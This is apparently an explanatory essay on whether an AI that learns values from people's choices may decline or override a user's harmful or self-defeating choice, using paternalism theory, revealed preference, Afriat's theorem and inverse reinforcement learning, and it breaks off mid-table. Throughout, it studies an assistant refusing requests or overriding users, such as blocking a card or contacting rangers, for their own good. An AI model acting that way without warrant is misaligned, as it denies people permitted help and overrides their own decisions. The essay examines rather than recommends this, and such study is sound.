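# Whether an AI that learns values from people's choices may reject a harmful or self-defeating one

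## What would it mean for an AI to have grounds to reject someone's choice?

Many AI systems learn what people want from what people choose. A recommender system, the software that picks the next video or article on a platform, learns mainly from what users click on and watch. A chat assistant learns in part from people's judgments of its answers. In both cases, developers treat a choice as a sign of a preference and build the system to satisfy that preference. Economists use a similar idea called revealed preference, a ranking of options that an observer attributes to a person based only on her choices.

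But people sometimes choose things that hurt them or ruin plans they care about. A human adviser who sees this can draw on professional training, common sense or her own view of a good life. A system that learned from people's choices has a record of those choices to go on. Computer science, economics and moral philosophy all bear on whether such a record could ever give the system grounds to reject a choice, and the philosophical work is by far the oldest.

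Three imaginary people will serve as test cases. Ana asks her AI assistant to order a supplement, not knowing that it interacts with the medicine she takes every day. She is making a mistaken choice, one that rests on a false belief about the facts. Ben has been gambling more than he can afford, and last month he had his assistant cap his spending so that he would stop. Tonight he asks it to lift the cap. His choice is self-defeating because it frustrates one of his own aims. Carla, an experienced climber, asks her assistant to arrange a trip to climb a cliff without a rope. She knows how people die doing this and has thought it over calmly for months. She is making a considered harmful choice, one that endangers her but that she makes with full information and after reflection.

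*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists reasons why people prefer things that harm them: they do not know the effect, they suffer from addiction, they discount the future steeply, or they want to hurt themselves. Ana and Ben fit that list, but Carla does not, because she wants to climb and accepts the danger without wishing to be hurt.

Doctors, friends and legislators faced such choices long before computers existed. AI raises the question afresh because developers train systems on people's behaviour and preferences, and people now let those systems act for them. Recommenders rely primarily on behavioural data, as *Recommended Selves* (2026) notes. For language models, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes the dominant method as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers collect people's preferences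 among a model's answers and train the model on the aggregate. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, warns that some actions a model takes through software tools, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are difficult or impossible to reverse. An assistant that can place Ana's order must either place it or not when she asks. Many assistants comply unless a safety rule intervenes, according to *Position* (2026), which proposes that developers optimise language models for well-being. *Positive Alignment* (2026) leaves open when, if ever, a system might acceptably resist what a user says she wants for the sake of her longer-term flourishing.

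### Advising, declining and overriding

Advising means giving information or an opinion. Declining means withholding help, and overriding means bringing about a different outcome against the person's choice. Only declining and overriding reject a choice, so someone who advises Carla against the climb and then books her train has not rejected her choice.

| | Advise | Decline | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
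| Ana | Tell her about the interaction | Refuse to place the order | Cancel an order she placed herself |
| Ben | Remind him why he set the cap | Leave him to lift the cap himself | Block his other bank card |
| Carla | Show her the cliff's accident record | Refuse to book the trip | Get the park rangers to stop her |

Advice needs the least justification because it leaves the decision with the person. It does take up attention, and heavy-handed advice can provoke reactance, psychologists' term for resistance to pressure. But if the assistant is wrong about the pharmacology, Ana loses a minute reading a warning and then orders the supplement anyway. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), thought the law could even require sellers to label poisons, since no buyer can want not to know that a product is poisonous.

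When an assistant declines to help, it removes one way for a person to act on her choice. If it is wrong to decline, Ana has to find another shop for no good reason. How much of a burden this is depends on her other options. Mill observed of taxes on drink that every rise in price is a prohibition for those who cannot afford it. Similarly, if the assistant has sole control over Ben's cap, its refusal determines what he can do that evening as much as an override would. However, a friend who will not drive Carla to the cliff withholds only help that was his to give, and he need not prove that she is wrong to go. It is much less clear whether an assistant has the same latitude, since Carla pays for it to act on her behalf.

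Overriding a person's choice requires still stronger grounds. The choice must be bad, and the assistant's judgement must also be good enough to decide the outcome in place of the person's own. She cannot avoid an override by going elsewhere, and if the assistant is wrong, she loses what she chose, sometimes permanently.

An AI can also combine these responses. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that an assistant should act as a fiduciary, someone bound to serve another's interests as a lawyer serves a client's. Such an assistant might refuse certain egregious acts but still give out information that could harm the user, such as information about vaping. The considerations the paper treats as relevant include how severe and likely the harm is, and whether it affects only the user or others too.

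### What could be wrong with a choice

The first possible ground for rejecting a choice is that it does not serve the person's own ends. A person's ends are the things she wants for their own sake, and her means are the steps she takes towards them. Ana's case is the plainest example, because she wants the supplement only as a means to being well, and it is a poor one. Ben's case looks similar, but tonight he also wants to gamble, so rejecting his choice on this ground requires explaining why the aim he had last month should count as his end while tonight's should not.

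Carla's means suit her end, so anyone who wants to reject her choice for her own sake has to make the stronger claim that the end itself is bad for her.

The remaining ground doesn't depend on the chooser's good. Helping may be wrong because Carla could fall on people below, or because the law forbids the climb. Some philosophers add that certain acts are simply wrong and that this alone can justify a ban, a view known as legal moralism. A company may also have its own reasons, as when OpenAI's document lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals, alongside preventing serious harm "to users or others". The quoted phrase combines two different grounds, since only a refusal meant to protect the user requires a theory of what is good for the user.

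The distinction between failing one's own ends and having bad ones is harder to maintain than it seems. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe asks whether the person is mistaken by a standard internal to her own outlook or by one wholly external to it, and he counts her "true" or "ideal" self as internal. A critic who objects to Carla's ends might then claim to be serving them, by saying that her ideal self would stay at home.

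### Paternalism, soft and hard

Interfering with a choice for the chooser's own good is paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for it: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, by act or omission; does so without that person's consent; and does so only because they believe it will promote that person's welfare, interests or values. Because omissions count, refusing to carry out a choice can be paternalistic, just as overriding it can. A refusal purely for the sake of bystanders is not paternalistic, though it may be wrong for other reasons. The consent condition is hard to apply to Ben's case, because he agreed to a later refusal when he set the cap and is trying to withdraw that agreement tonight.

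Soft paternalism permits interference only where the choice was not made "in a substantially voluntary way" (Arneson 1998, *Paternalism*). Ignorance or a loss of control can make a choice less than voluntary. Hard paternalism holds that interference is sometimes right even when the person is informed and competent.

Mill's principle, now known as the harm principle, appears to forbid both. He wrote that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others: "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a ..." He exempted children, and he gave an example that soft paternalists have used ever since. If someone starts across a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the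 river.

Mill held that when harm is possible but not certain, only the person himself can judge whether his reason for running the risk is good enough. Others should warn him and then let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. Few requests to an assistant resemble the bridge example. There is time to warn Ana before the order goes through. Carla already knows about the risk she faces, so Mill would give her at most a warning. Ben's case is less clear, because the pull of the game might amount to the sort of excitement Mill had in mind. A hard paternalist would disagree with Mill about Carla, and would sometimes hold the walker back from the bridge even after learning that he knew about the damage and wanted to cross.

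Soft and hard paternalists disagree about what condition a chooser must be in before anyone may interfere. The encyclopedia uses another pair of terms, weak and strong, for whether interference may address only mistaken means or also mistaken ends. A weak paternalist interferes only with means that are likely to defeat the person's ends, so he would make a motorist wear a seat belt if she really prefers safety to convenience. A strong paternalist would also make a motorcyclist wear a helmet when she truly prefers the wind in her hair. The two distinctions give different tests in Ben's case. To interfere with him, a soft paternalist has to show that he is not in control of himself tonight. A weak paternalist has to show only that lifting the cap would defeat Ben's purpose, even if he chooses to lift it voluntarily.

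Arneson reports two arguments for giving an adult's choice this protection. The practical argument is that a policy of permitting paternalism tends to do more harm than good in the long run. The other is that people have a right of autonomy, which paternalism violates whether or not its consequences are good. An AI system that predicted harm accurately enough could in principle overcome the practical argument, but no amount of accuracy would answer the argument from autonomy.

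### What makes a life go well

Whether an end can be bad for the person who has it depends on what well-being is, meaning what makes a life good for the person living it. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) sorts theories of well-being into three groups, a division that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes as standard. Hedonist theories hold that what is best for someone is what would make her life happiest. Desire-fulfilment theories hold that it is what would best fulfil her desires throughout her life. Objective list theories hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

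A hedonist could tell Carla that her goal is bad for her if the climb and the chance of an early death make for a less happy life. A desire-fulfilment theorist could say so only if she would not want the climb knowing all the facts, or if it conflicts with what she wants from her life as a whole. An objective list theorist has a standard beyond her desires, but it need not count against the climb. Parfit's sample list counts developing one's abilities as good and being deprived of liberty as bad.

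Desire-fulfilment theories also have to specify which desires count. In an example from Parfit that bears on Ben, someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. Supplies are ample, and neither the injection nor its after-effects are pleasant or painful. If we add up fulfilled desires, weighted by strength, the addiction has made your life better. Parfit finds this implausible. He prefers versions of the theory that count only "global" desires, which are about one's life, or some part of it, as a whole. Your global preference would be not to be an addict. In Ben's case, the same desires could favour lifting the cap if we add them all up by strength, and keeping it if we count only the global ones.

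Parfit also borrows the philosopher John Rawls's case of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. The man knows he could do important mathematics instead, but he still prefers counting. A desire-fulfilment theory may imply that counting is the better life for him. Anyone who finds that absurd needs a standard independent of his desires, even his well-informed ones. According to Parfit, only the objective list theory appeals directly to facts about value. The versions of hedonism and desire-fulfilment theory he discusses at length appeal only to what a person prefers, or would prefer if she knew the facts.

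### The question

Revealed preference theory, as economists have often used it, gives an AI no grounds to reject a choice as bad for the person making it. Ostapiuk (2024), in *Libertarian paternalism and the capability approach*, explains that the theory assumes people choose what is best for them, in which case no choice could be bad for its chooser. Without that assumption, we need a way to tell which choices are bad for the chooser, and Ostapiuk warns that this opens a Pandora's box of paternalism.

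The question is therefore whether data about choices, with nothing added, can supply any of the three kinds of ground. The data may include everything people picked, bought, clicked on or rated, along with the options they passed over. "Nothing added" excludes any assumption about how people err, including those that inverse reinforcement learning requires to infer goals from behaviour. It also excludes any theory of well-being, the standard of what a person is really free to do and be from the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, and any moral rule that developers write in by hand.

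To show that a choice fails the person's own ends, data about choices would have to establish both what she wants and that this choice will not achieve it. To show that an end is bad for her, they would have to establish that something she wants for its own sake makes her life worse. To support an objection based on other people or the law, they would have to establish that helping her is wrong regardless of its effect on her. Gabriel argues that AI "cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices", because studying what people do is not enough to work out what they ought to do. His argument concerns ethics in general, but whether lifting the cap would serve Ben's own ends looks more like a question of fact, so data about choices seem most likely to establish the first kind of ground.

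## What do a person's choices show about what she wants and what is good for her?

The phrase "revealed preference" often combines two claims, that a person's choices reveal what she prefers and that satisfying her preferences is what makes her better off. Someone can accept either claim without the other. A friend who watches Carla pack for the cliff may be sure that she prefers climbing to staying at home, and still think that home would be better for her. Another friend may think that Ana's life goes better when she gets what she wants, but doubt that ordering this supplement shows what she wants. A system that learns from choices alone and treats what it learns as the user's good relies on both claims being true.

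### Samuelson's test for consistency

In 1938, the American economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference, a way to infer people's preferences from purchases and prices, which anyone can record. Economists had explained purchases by utility, the satisfaction people get from goods, which nobody can observe directly. *Is The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference Falsifiable?*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, presents Samuelson's idea as a response to critics who attacked utility as purely subjective. When someone buys one bundle of goods although another cost no more, economists say she has revealed a preference for the bundle she bought.

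Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference is a test of whether the preferences shown by a person's choices are consistent. If her choices reveal a preference for bundle A over a different bundle B, they must never reveal a preference for B over A. Someone who always buys her single favourite among the bundles she can afford will pass.

Imagine a shopper who buys only tea and coffee.

| | Price of tea, price of coffee | Cost of A (1 tea, 2 coffees) | Cost of B (2 teas, 1 coffee) | She buys |
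|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1, 2 | 5 | 4 | A |
| Friday | 2, 1 | 4 | 5 | B |

On Monday a shopper buys bundle A for 5, when bundle B costs 4. She could have bought B and spent the remaining 1 on more tea, so if more is better, she must like A more than B. By Friday the prices have swapped, and she buys B for 5 when A costs 4. By the same reasoning, this implies that she likes B more than A, so no ranking of the two bundles fits both choices.

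An economist with only these figures can see that something is wrong but cannot tell which purchase was the error, because each looks sensible without the other. Swapping the labels on tea and coffee turns Monday's prices and purchase into Friday's, so any rule that used only prices and quantities to class one day's purchase as an error would class the other as an error too. The economist could favor the later purchase on the ground that people learn, but that would add an assumption about how people err.

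There may have been no error. Sen argued in *Rational Fools* (1977) that an observer who sees someone choose x over y, and then promptly y over x, has to conclude that she is inconsistent or that her preferences are changing. The longer the gap between the choices, the harder it is to tell which. Sen also doubted that a single act of choice was the right thing to examine, because people like variety. And the shopper bought more of whatever was more expensive each time, as she might if she took a high price as a sign of quality.

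Economists can at least measure how serious an inconsistency is. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, discuss an approach to imperfect choice that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1973. The usual measure is the proportion by which the shopper's budgets would have to shrink for the contradiction to disappear, which here is a fifth. With 4 to spend instead of 5, she could only just have afforded the bundle she passed over, and her purchases would no longer imply a strict preference in both directions. But that figure describes the two purchases together, so it doesn't show which of them was the error.

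The record of Ben's choices is much like the shopper's. It shows that he set a cap last month and asked to lift it tonight, but not that he set it to stop gambling. The assistant knows that only if he said so or if it inferred this from something other than those two choices.

### What Afriat's theorem adds

Comparing bundles two at a time misses some inconsistencies. A shopper might reveal a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A without reversing her preference between any two. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such cycles. A purchased bundle is revealed preferred to another if the other cost no more at the time, and strictly revealed preferred if the other cost less. A record of purchases violates the axiom if it contains a chain in which each purchase is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

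Anyone who maximises a utility function that rises with every extra good will pass this test. Afriat proved the converse in 1967. If a finite record of purchases passes, the shopper could have been maximising a single utility function throughout, one that is continuous, increasing in every good, and concave, so that extra units never become more valuable as she gets more of them.

As Dziewulski and colleagues set it out, the proof turns the question into arithmetic. For each purchase t, we look for a number u(t), which stands for the utility of the bundle, and a positive number λ(t), which stands for how much utility an extra unit of money would have brought at that moment. For every pair of purchases s and t, the numbers must satisfy:

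u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of bundle s at t's prices − cost of bundle t at t's prices)

If such numbers exist, we can build the utility function from them. To score a bundle, we substitute it for s, compute the right-hand side for each recorded purchase, and take the lowest result. No such numbers exist for the tea and coffee shopper. Each bundle she passed over cost 1 less than the one she bought, so the conditions are u(B) ≤ u(A) − λ(A) and u(A) ≤ u(B) − λ(B). Adding them gives λ(A) + λ(B) ≤ 0, which is impossible for two positive numbers.

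A computer can run this check quickly on a long record, but passing it means rather little. The theorem implies that consistency is all that utility maximisation requires of purchases, so no further test of a record that passes could show that the person wasn't maximising any utility function. Passing also doesn't settle what she likes. Suppose our shopper had bought the cheaper bundle each time: B for 4 on Monday, when A cost 5, and A for 4 on Friday, when B cost 5. She passes, because the bundle she turned down always cost more than she spent. But her purchases fit equally well with liking A more, liking B more, or not caring which she gets.

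Even finding a person's choices inconsistent requires an assumption from outside the record, such as that people want more. Without some such restriction, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, every possible record fits a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles of goods. Assuming that people want more is harmless enough for groceries, but less so for an assistant watching Ben gamble, since Ben thinks he would be better off gambling less.

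Ana could pass a consistency test for the rest of her life. While she believes that the supplement is safe, she will order it steadily and respond sensibly to its price, so her orders will not reveal that her belief is false. They would look the same if she knew about the interaction and did not care. Carla has thought about the climb for months, and her choices are probably more consistent than most people's. The test might show that Ben's choices are inconsistent, but the assistant could not use it to determine which of his two requests to reject.

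### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that judging choices consistent or inconsistent on their own is confused. In his best-known example, a dinner guest is offered a fruit basket that holds one apple. She would like it but takes nothing, because she does not want to seem greedy. If there were a second apple, she would take the first. The extra apple reverses her choice between the first apple and nothing, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, even though she follows the same rule of manners both times.

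A person's choice can depend on what other options she has, which Sen calls menu-dependence. To know whether she has made a mistake, we have to know what she was trying to do. Sen concludes more generally that we can judge whether choices are consistent only by reference to something external to them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

An economist might reply that the guest's choices are consistent once the options are described properly. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple when there is another" are different options, and the guest can rank the first below going without and the second above it. But the economist had to know about manners to see that this difference matters. If she may redescribe options without knowing anything about motives, she can make any reversal look consistent. She could, for example, count coffee on Monday and coffee on Friday as different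 options, and then the tea and coffee shopper would not have contradicted herself either.

Behavioural economists have collected many apparent departures from rational choice. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* reviews the major ones in light of Sen's critique. Many are compatible with even the narrowest model of rational choice, though a few require a radical extension of it. According to Ostapiuk, the behavioural economists who want to steer people towards better choices treat inconsistency as proof of irrationality, whereas Sen expects it to disappear in most cases once we know a person's values and motives.

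A system that treats reversals in a person's choices as signs of a mistake would constantly flag choices that make sense in context. Consider a man who orders wine when he eats with friends and water when he eats with his brother, a recovering alcoholic. If the record lists only his orders, he appears unable to make up his mind about wine. A fuller record might show that he switches to water whenever his brother is there. The system would still need some knowledge of families and alcoholism to recognise the switch as considerate, rather than as a sign of a weakness for wine that he gives in to when his brother is away.

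### Sympathy and commitment

The dinner guest at least wants the apple for herself. In *Rational Fools*, Sen considered people who choose for the sake of something other than their own well-being. He distinguished two ways of caring about others. If hearing about torture makes you sick and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy, because other people's suffering lowers your own well-being. If it doesn't make you feel any worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you act from commitment.

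Economic theory can accommodate sympathy fairly easily. Ostapiuk cites the economist Gary Becker's example of a wife who doesn't read in bed, to avoid disturbing her husband. His comfort adds to her utility, so she is still doing what is best for herself, broadly understood. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, complicates this a little by finding two kinds of sympathy in Sen's essay, a feeling about other people and a motive for acting. But he agrees that commitment, which may lead a person to choose something she knows is worse for her, is the greater threat to the orthodox theory.

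Sen's broader complaint was that economists' definitions hide all this. If an economist says that you prefer whatever you choose, and defines your utility as a number that represents those preferences, then you will appear to maximise your own utility whether you are an egoist, an altruist or a militant. Sen called the result a "remarkably mute theory". He did not think it empty, because he agreed with Samuelson that people could in principle violate its consistency requirement, and he said that the requirement had surprising power to generate predictions about demand. He objected that the approach presumes too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which welfare is only one, and too little, because we can also learn what people want in other ways, including by asking them.

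*Construing Sen on Commitment* (2023) calls Sen's account of commitment perhaps one of his most controversial claims, because he holds that no version of rational choice theory, however broad, can make sense of commitment. The philosopher Daniel Hausman agrees with Sen that revealed preference theory is wrong. But in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005), Hausman would keep a single concept of preference and study the many factors that shape it, whereas Sen wants economists to recognise several concepts. On Hausman's approach, we could say that a committed person prefers the option she chooses, but not for her own sake. On either view, an observer who sees only her choice cannot infer her welfare from it.

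Commitment also limits what an assistant can conclude from discovering that a choice is bad for someone's welfare. Suppose a woman works night shifts to pay off her brother's debts. A system that learned from her hours might conclude that she likes working at night. A better-informed system might work out that the shifts are damaging her health and refuse to book any more. It would be right about her health but would still frustrate one of her goals, because she wasn't choosing what was best for herself.

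### If welfare is whatever people choose

The problem so far has been how to infer preferences from choices. If we assume that problem away and take a person's welfare to be the satisfaction of her revealed preferences, then by definition one option is better for her than another if and only if she prefers it, and she prefers it if and only if she chooses it when she could have had the other.

The statement "Ana chose the supplement, but going without it was better for her" is false by definition. Her choosing the supplement means that she preferred it, and her preferring it means that it was better for her than going without. The statement therefore implies that each option was better for her than the other, which is a contradiction. It would still be false if a pharmacist proved that the drug interaction would put her in hospital.

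The same goes for Carla. If she dies on the cliff, we may say that she got an outcome she hoped to avoid, but not that she made a choice that was bad for her, because choosing the climb made it better for her than staying at home. An assistant built on these definitions could have no ground for rejecting either woman's choice for her own sake. More data or computing power wouldn't change this, because it follows from the definitions.

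The conflict between Ben's choices doesn't give the assistant grounds to reject tonight's. If the definitions relate each choice to the moment when he makes it, then keeping the cap was better for him last month and lifting it is better for him tonight. If they don't, keeping the cap is both better and worse for him than lifting it, so he has no ranking by which the assistant could judge tonight's choice to be the bad one.

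Sen noted in *Rational Fools* that this approach has to define a person's future interests by how she assesses them today, and he credited Parfit with showing him why this matters. Tomorrow's rent therefore has only the weight Ben gives it tonight. If he would rather gamble the money, the definitions imply that gambling it is better for him, even when his future interests are included. Pointing to what the losses will do to him tomorrow does not change that result.

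Many economists would object that they never meant "utility" as a word for welfare. Hersch notes in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* that utility, in the standard technical sense, is only a numerical representation of how someone ranks her options, and that economic theory itself does not need to connect it with well-being. This reading avoids the contradiction, because the theory neither supports nor excludes the statement that Ana chose what was worse for her. But then a system that has learned her utility function perfectly has learned nothing about what is good for her, so this reading also gives it no ground for rejecting her choice.

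If people can make choices that are bad for them, we have to give up one of the two definitions. We could keep the idea that welfare is preference satisfaction and deny that choices always reveal preferences. This fits Ana's case, because she might never have wanted the supplement if she had known the facts, and it leads towards theories of informed preference. It does little to show that Carla's choice is bad for her, because she has the facts. A critic of her choice will probably have to deny that satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well.

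### Preferences as evidence of welfare

In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) try to defend welfare economics without equating welfare with the satisfaction of preferences. Much public policy relies on cost-benefit analysis, which infers people's preferences from what they would pay for something and treats the satisfaction of those preferences as a measure of welfare. Hausman and McPherson think it obvious that this measure is not the same thing as welfare. People's preferences are not always self-interested, and false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. But when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what serves them, their preferences are reliable evidence of what is good for them.

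Hersch spells out three conditions that Hausman's view places on using a person's choices as evidence of what is good for her. She must have true beliefs about her options, be competent at evaluating what is good for her, and aim at her own good when she chooses. Someone who drinks a glass of water without knowing that it contains arsenic fails the condition about beliefs. Someone who knowingly drinks it to convince the authorities that the water supply is poisoned fails the condition about aims. So does a smoker who correctly judges that smoking is bad for her but keeps smoking out of weakness of will.

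Ana is like the person with the arsenic, so her order is no evidence that the supplement is good for her. Ben may resemble the smoker, but we would need to know what he thinks tonight about gambling. Carla is harder to place because it depends on why she climbs. If she thinks climbing makes her life better, she seems to meet all the conditions, and her choice is evidence that the climb is good for her. If she climbs for some other reason, such as to honour a friend who died, her choice is not evidence either way about her welfare.

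If we treat a person's choices as evidence of what is good for her, we can still say that she chose badly, because evidence can mislead. But Hausman concedes that an observer needs "some notion of what is good for people" to know whether they are competent judges of their own good, or are even aiming at it. He hopes that platitudes will be enough, meaning claims that most people agree are true other things being equal, such as that enjoyment adds to well-being and illness reduces it. An observer could then use these claims without first settling the philosophical dispute about welfare.

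Platitudes would be enough for an assistant in Ana's case, where everyone agrees that a dangerous drug interaction is bad for her. In Carla's case they conflict. Most people would agree that injury makes a life worse and that achievement and exhilaration make it better, but these platitudes don't include a way to weigh one against another. Hersch observes that platitudes are useful mainly in cases where nobody was in doubt. He suggests reading Hausman as extrapolating from those cases, so that if people choose well where we can check, we may trust their choices in similar cases where we can't. The assistant then has to decide whether a ropeless climb is similar to the cases where people choose well, and it can't determine that from Carla's choices.

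Hersch's main objection is that platitudes can equally support relying on surveys of life satisfaction, or on measures such as life expectancy. When these disagree with people's choices, Hausman's account gives no reason to go with the choices. Sarch (2015) similarly argues that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence, or the best we have. If Hersch is right, an assistant that had both Ben's gambling history and his answers to a monthly survey about his life would have no reason to favor the gambling history. An assistant could then reject a choice because it had better evidence about the person's welfare, but that evidence would come from outside the record of choices.

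### Gabriel on aligning AI with revealed preferences

Gabriel considers revealed preferences as a possible target for AI, alongside instructions, intentions, interests and values. He sees advantages in using them. A system that tracked people's preferences could respond appropriately in real time and avoid doing things nobody wants. It would also use data it can get, and economists have studied the approach in depth.

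His practical worries are about how much can be inferred from the data. Many different goals could explain the same behaviour, which is a central problem for machine learning methods that try to infer goals from behaviour. Choices also provide reliable information only about situations that people actually face. Few people's records contain many decisions about emergencies, where a wrong guess could do the most damage, and most users will never have chosen whether to risk their lives on a cliff.

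Gabriel thinks there is a deeper philosophical problem, which is that it is unclear why revealed preferences should have any authority over what an AI does. Satisfying them is at best a very weak proxy for something that matters more, such as happiness or autonomy. He is concerned about preferences that harm the people who have them, preferences that have adapted to deprivation, and preferences about other people's lives. Some people want to control their neighbours' private behaviour, and some want to see others fail. A system that automatically counts those preferences may reduce the freedom or happiness of the people they are about.

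A record of people's choices cannot by itself show that helping Carla would wrong someone else. It might well show that hikers avoid standing under climbers, but it might also show that some of Carla's neighbours would pay to keep women off the cliff. Both are preferences about what Carla does, and a system could estimate the strength of each. To give the hikers' preference weight and ignore the neighbours', the system would need a principle about which preferences entitle people to limit someone else's freedom, and a record of choices doesn't contain one.

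Gabriel's objections are strong against a system that takes revealed preferences as its goal, but weaker against one that uses those preferences as evidence, which is all Hausman's view requires. A doctor learns a great deal from patients' requests even though she knows these requests can be ill-informed or shaped by low expectations.

### What consumer sovereignty has going for it

Consumer sovereignty is the principle that consumers' choices, rather than someone else's opinion of what they need, should decide what they get. The objections above don't show that an expert or a machine would choose better for them. A person usually has information about her own life that an observer lacks. For example, Ana's doctor may have taken her off the medicine this morning without the assistant being told. The observer may also have its own interests, as when a company refuses a harmless request to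 avoid the risk of a lawsuit.

Economists who defend the principle need not believe that people are selfish, since they can follow Becker and count concern for others as part of what a person wants. They also need not believe that people never make mistakes. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* answers several of the most influential objections to the view that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, including that nobody could feasibly reconstruct those preferences. The informed-preference view is weaker than the position that produced the contradiction, because it allows that a person can fail to choose what she would prefer with better information.

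A defender of sovereignty can also drop the connection with welfare. Hersch mentions that a government might satisfy people's preferences because it thinks this is good in itself, or because an elected government ought to carry out the people's will. Similarly, Carla could admit that the climb is bad for her and still tell her assistant that the decision is hers. Sovereignty in this sense resembles the right of autonomy, so evidence that choices are a poor guide to welfare does not refute it, though other moral claims may still outweigh it.

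The principle is easiest to apply to Carla, who has made one decision and stuck to it. An assistant can follow it and still warn Ana, because she can exercise her authority better if she knows what she is ordering. Ben has given his assistant two incompatible instructions, one to bind him and a later one to release him. Both are his choices, so the principle that his choice should prevail doesn't settle which to follow, and the assistant needs a further reason to obey the later one.

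## How does a machine infer what a person wants, and when does it count a choice as a mistake?

An economist who finds that Ben's choices conflict can just report the conflict, but an assistant that has to decide what to do about his cap tonight must guess what he wants. Computer scientists often do this with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. A reward function is a numerical score over outcomes or actions. Most versions of IRL allow for people acting imperfectly on what they want, so they can classify some of Ben's evenings as errors. Which evenings they classify that way depends on an assumption about how he errs, and that assumption does not come from his behaviour.

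### From behaviour back to a reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a goal and finds behaviour that achieves it. A programmer describes the situations that can arise, called states, and the actions available in each. For Ben, a state might record how much money he has and whether the cap is on, and his actions each evening are to gamble or to save. The programmer also specifies how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and how much reward the action brings. A program then searches for the policy that earns the most reward over time, where a policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

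IRL infers the goal from the behaviour. The learner has the states, the actions, the probabilities and a record of what Ben did, but no rewards. It tries out a reward function, works out how someone pursuing that reward would behave, compares the result with the record, and adjusts the reward to bring the two closer. Many methods treat the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the excitement of an evening and the money left at the end of it. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the aim as finding weights under which a simulated Ben would collect as much of each feature, on average, as the real one does.

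In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, but found that many reward functions would make the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. A reward of zero for everything is always one of them, as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. If nothing Ben does earns any reward, then gambling every night, saving every night, tossing a coin and whatever he actually did are all optimal.

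Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the all-zero reward, under which there is no margin. But Ng and Russell chose that rule themselves, and it favours whichever goal makes the person look most successful. Their starting assumption also means that no choice can be an error, so an assistant built this way could not call Ana's order a mistake, and neither could one built on revealed preference.

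### Allowing for random error

Most later methods assume that people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes. In the noisy-choice model, the probability that a person takes an action is proportional to exp(b × its reward), where b measures how reliably she picks the better option. She chooses at random when b is zero and almost never errs when b is very large.

The formula is older than IRL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces a line from the economist Daniel McFadden's 1974 work on choice, through IRL, to a recent method of training language models on people's preferences between answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the formula as the standard model of human decision-making in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers usually fix b at one value.

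Suppose Ben gambled on 7 of the last 10 evenings and saved on the other 3. For simplicity, we treat the evenings as separate but identical choices, and score saving as 0 and gambling as r. The formula then puts the odds of gambling at exp(b × r) to 1. His actual odds are 7 to 3, so b × r must equal the natural logarithm of 7/3, which is 0.847. If we set b at 0.847, r is 1. The learner infers that gambling is worth 1 unit more to Ben than saving, so it counts the 3 evenings he saved as errors.

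The record fixes only the product b × r, so if b were half as large, r would have to be 2. In research on how people choose routes through a city, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) likewise notes that rescaling the noise can hide a rescaling of the reward. Rescaling alone doesn't change which evenings count as errors, but changing the sign of b does. If b were −0.847, meaning that Ben tends to pick whichever option is worse for him, his evenings would fit just as well with saving worth 1 unit more. Few people would believe that about Ben, but the ten evenings don't rule it out.

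If b is positive and a person faces the same choice repeatedly, the model infers that she wants the option she chooses most often and counts her rarer choices as mistakes. It can't count a choice she makes every time as a mistake, so each time Ana reorders the supplement, the learner becomes more confident that she values it.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict her smoking very well and still be wrong about what she values.

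### The same evenings with the opposite verdict

Now suppose that a night's gambling gives Ben a pleasure worth 4 tonight and a loss worth 6 later, when the bills arrive. Ben also has present bias, which means he gives more weight to what happens now than to what happens later. His bias halves the weight of anything later, so gambling seems worth 4 − 3 = +1 when he decides. If b is still 0.847, the model predicts that he will gamble on 70 per cent of evenings, as before. But gambling is really worth 4 − 6 = −2 to him, so the errors are now the seven evenings when he gambled.

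| | Random error only | Random error and present bias |
|---|---|---|
| What gambling is worth to Ben, compared with saving | +1 | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| How it looks to him when he decides | +1 | 4 − 3 = +1 |
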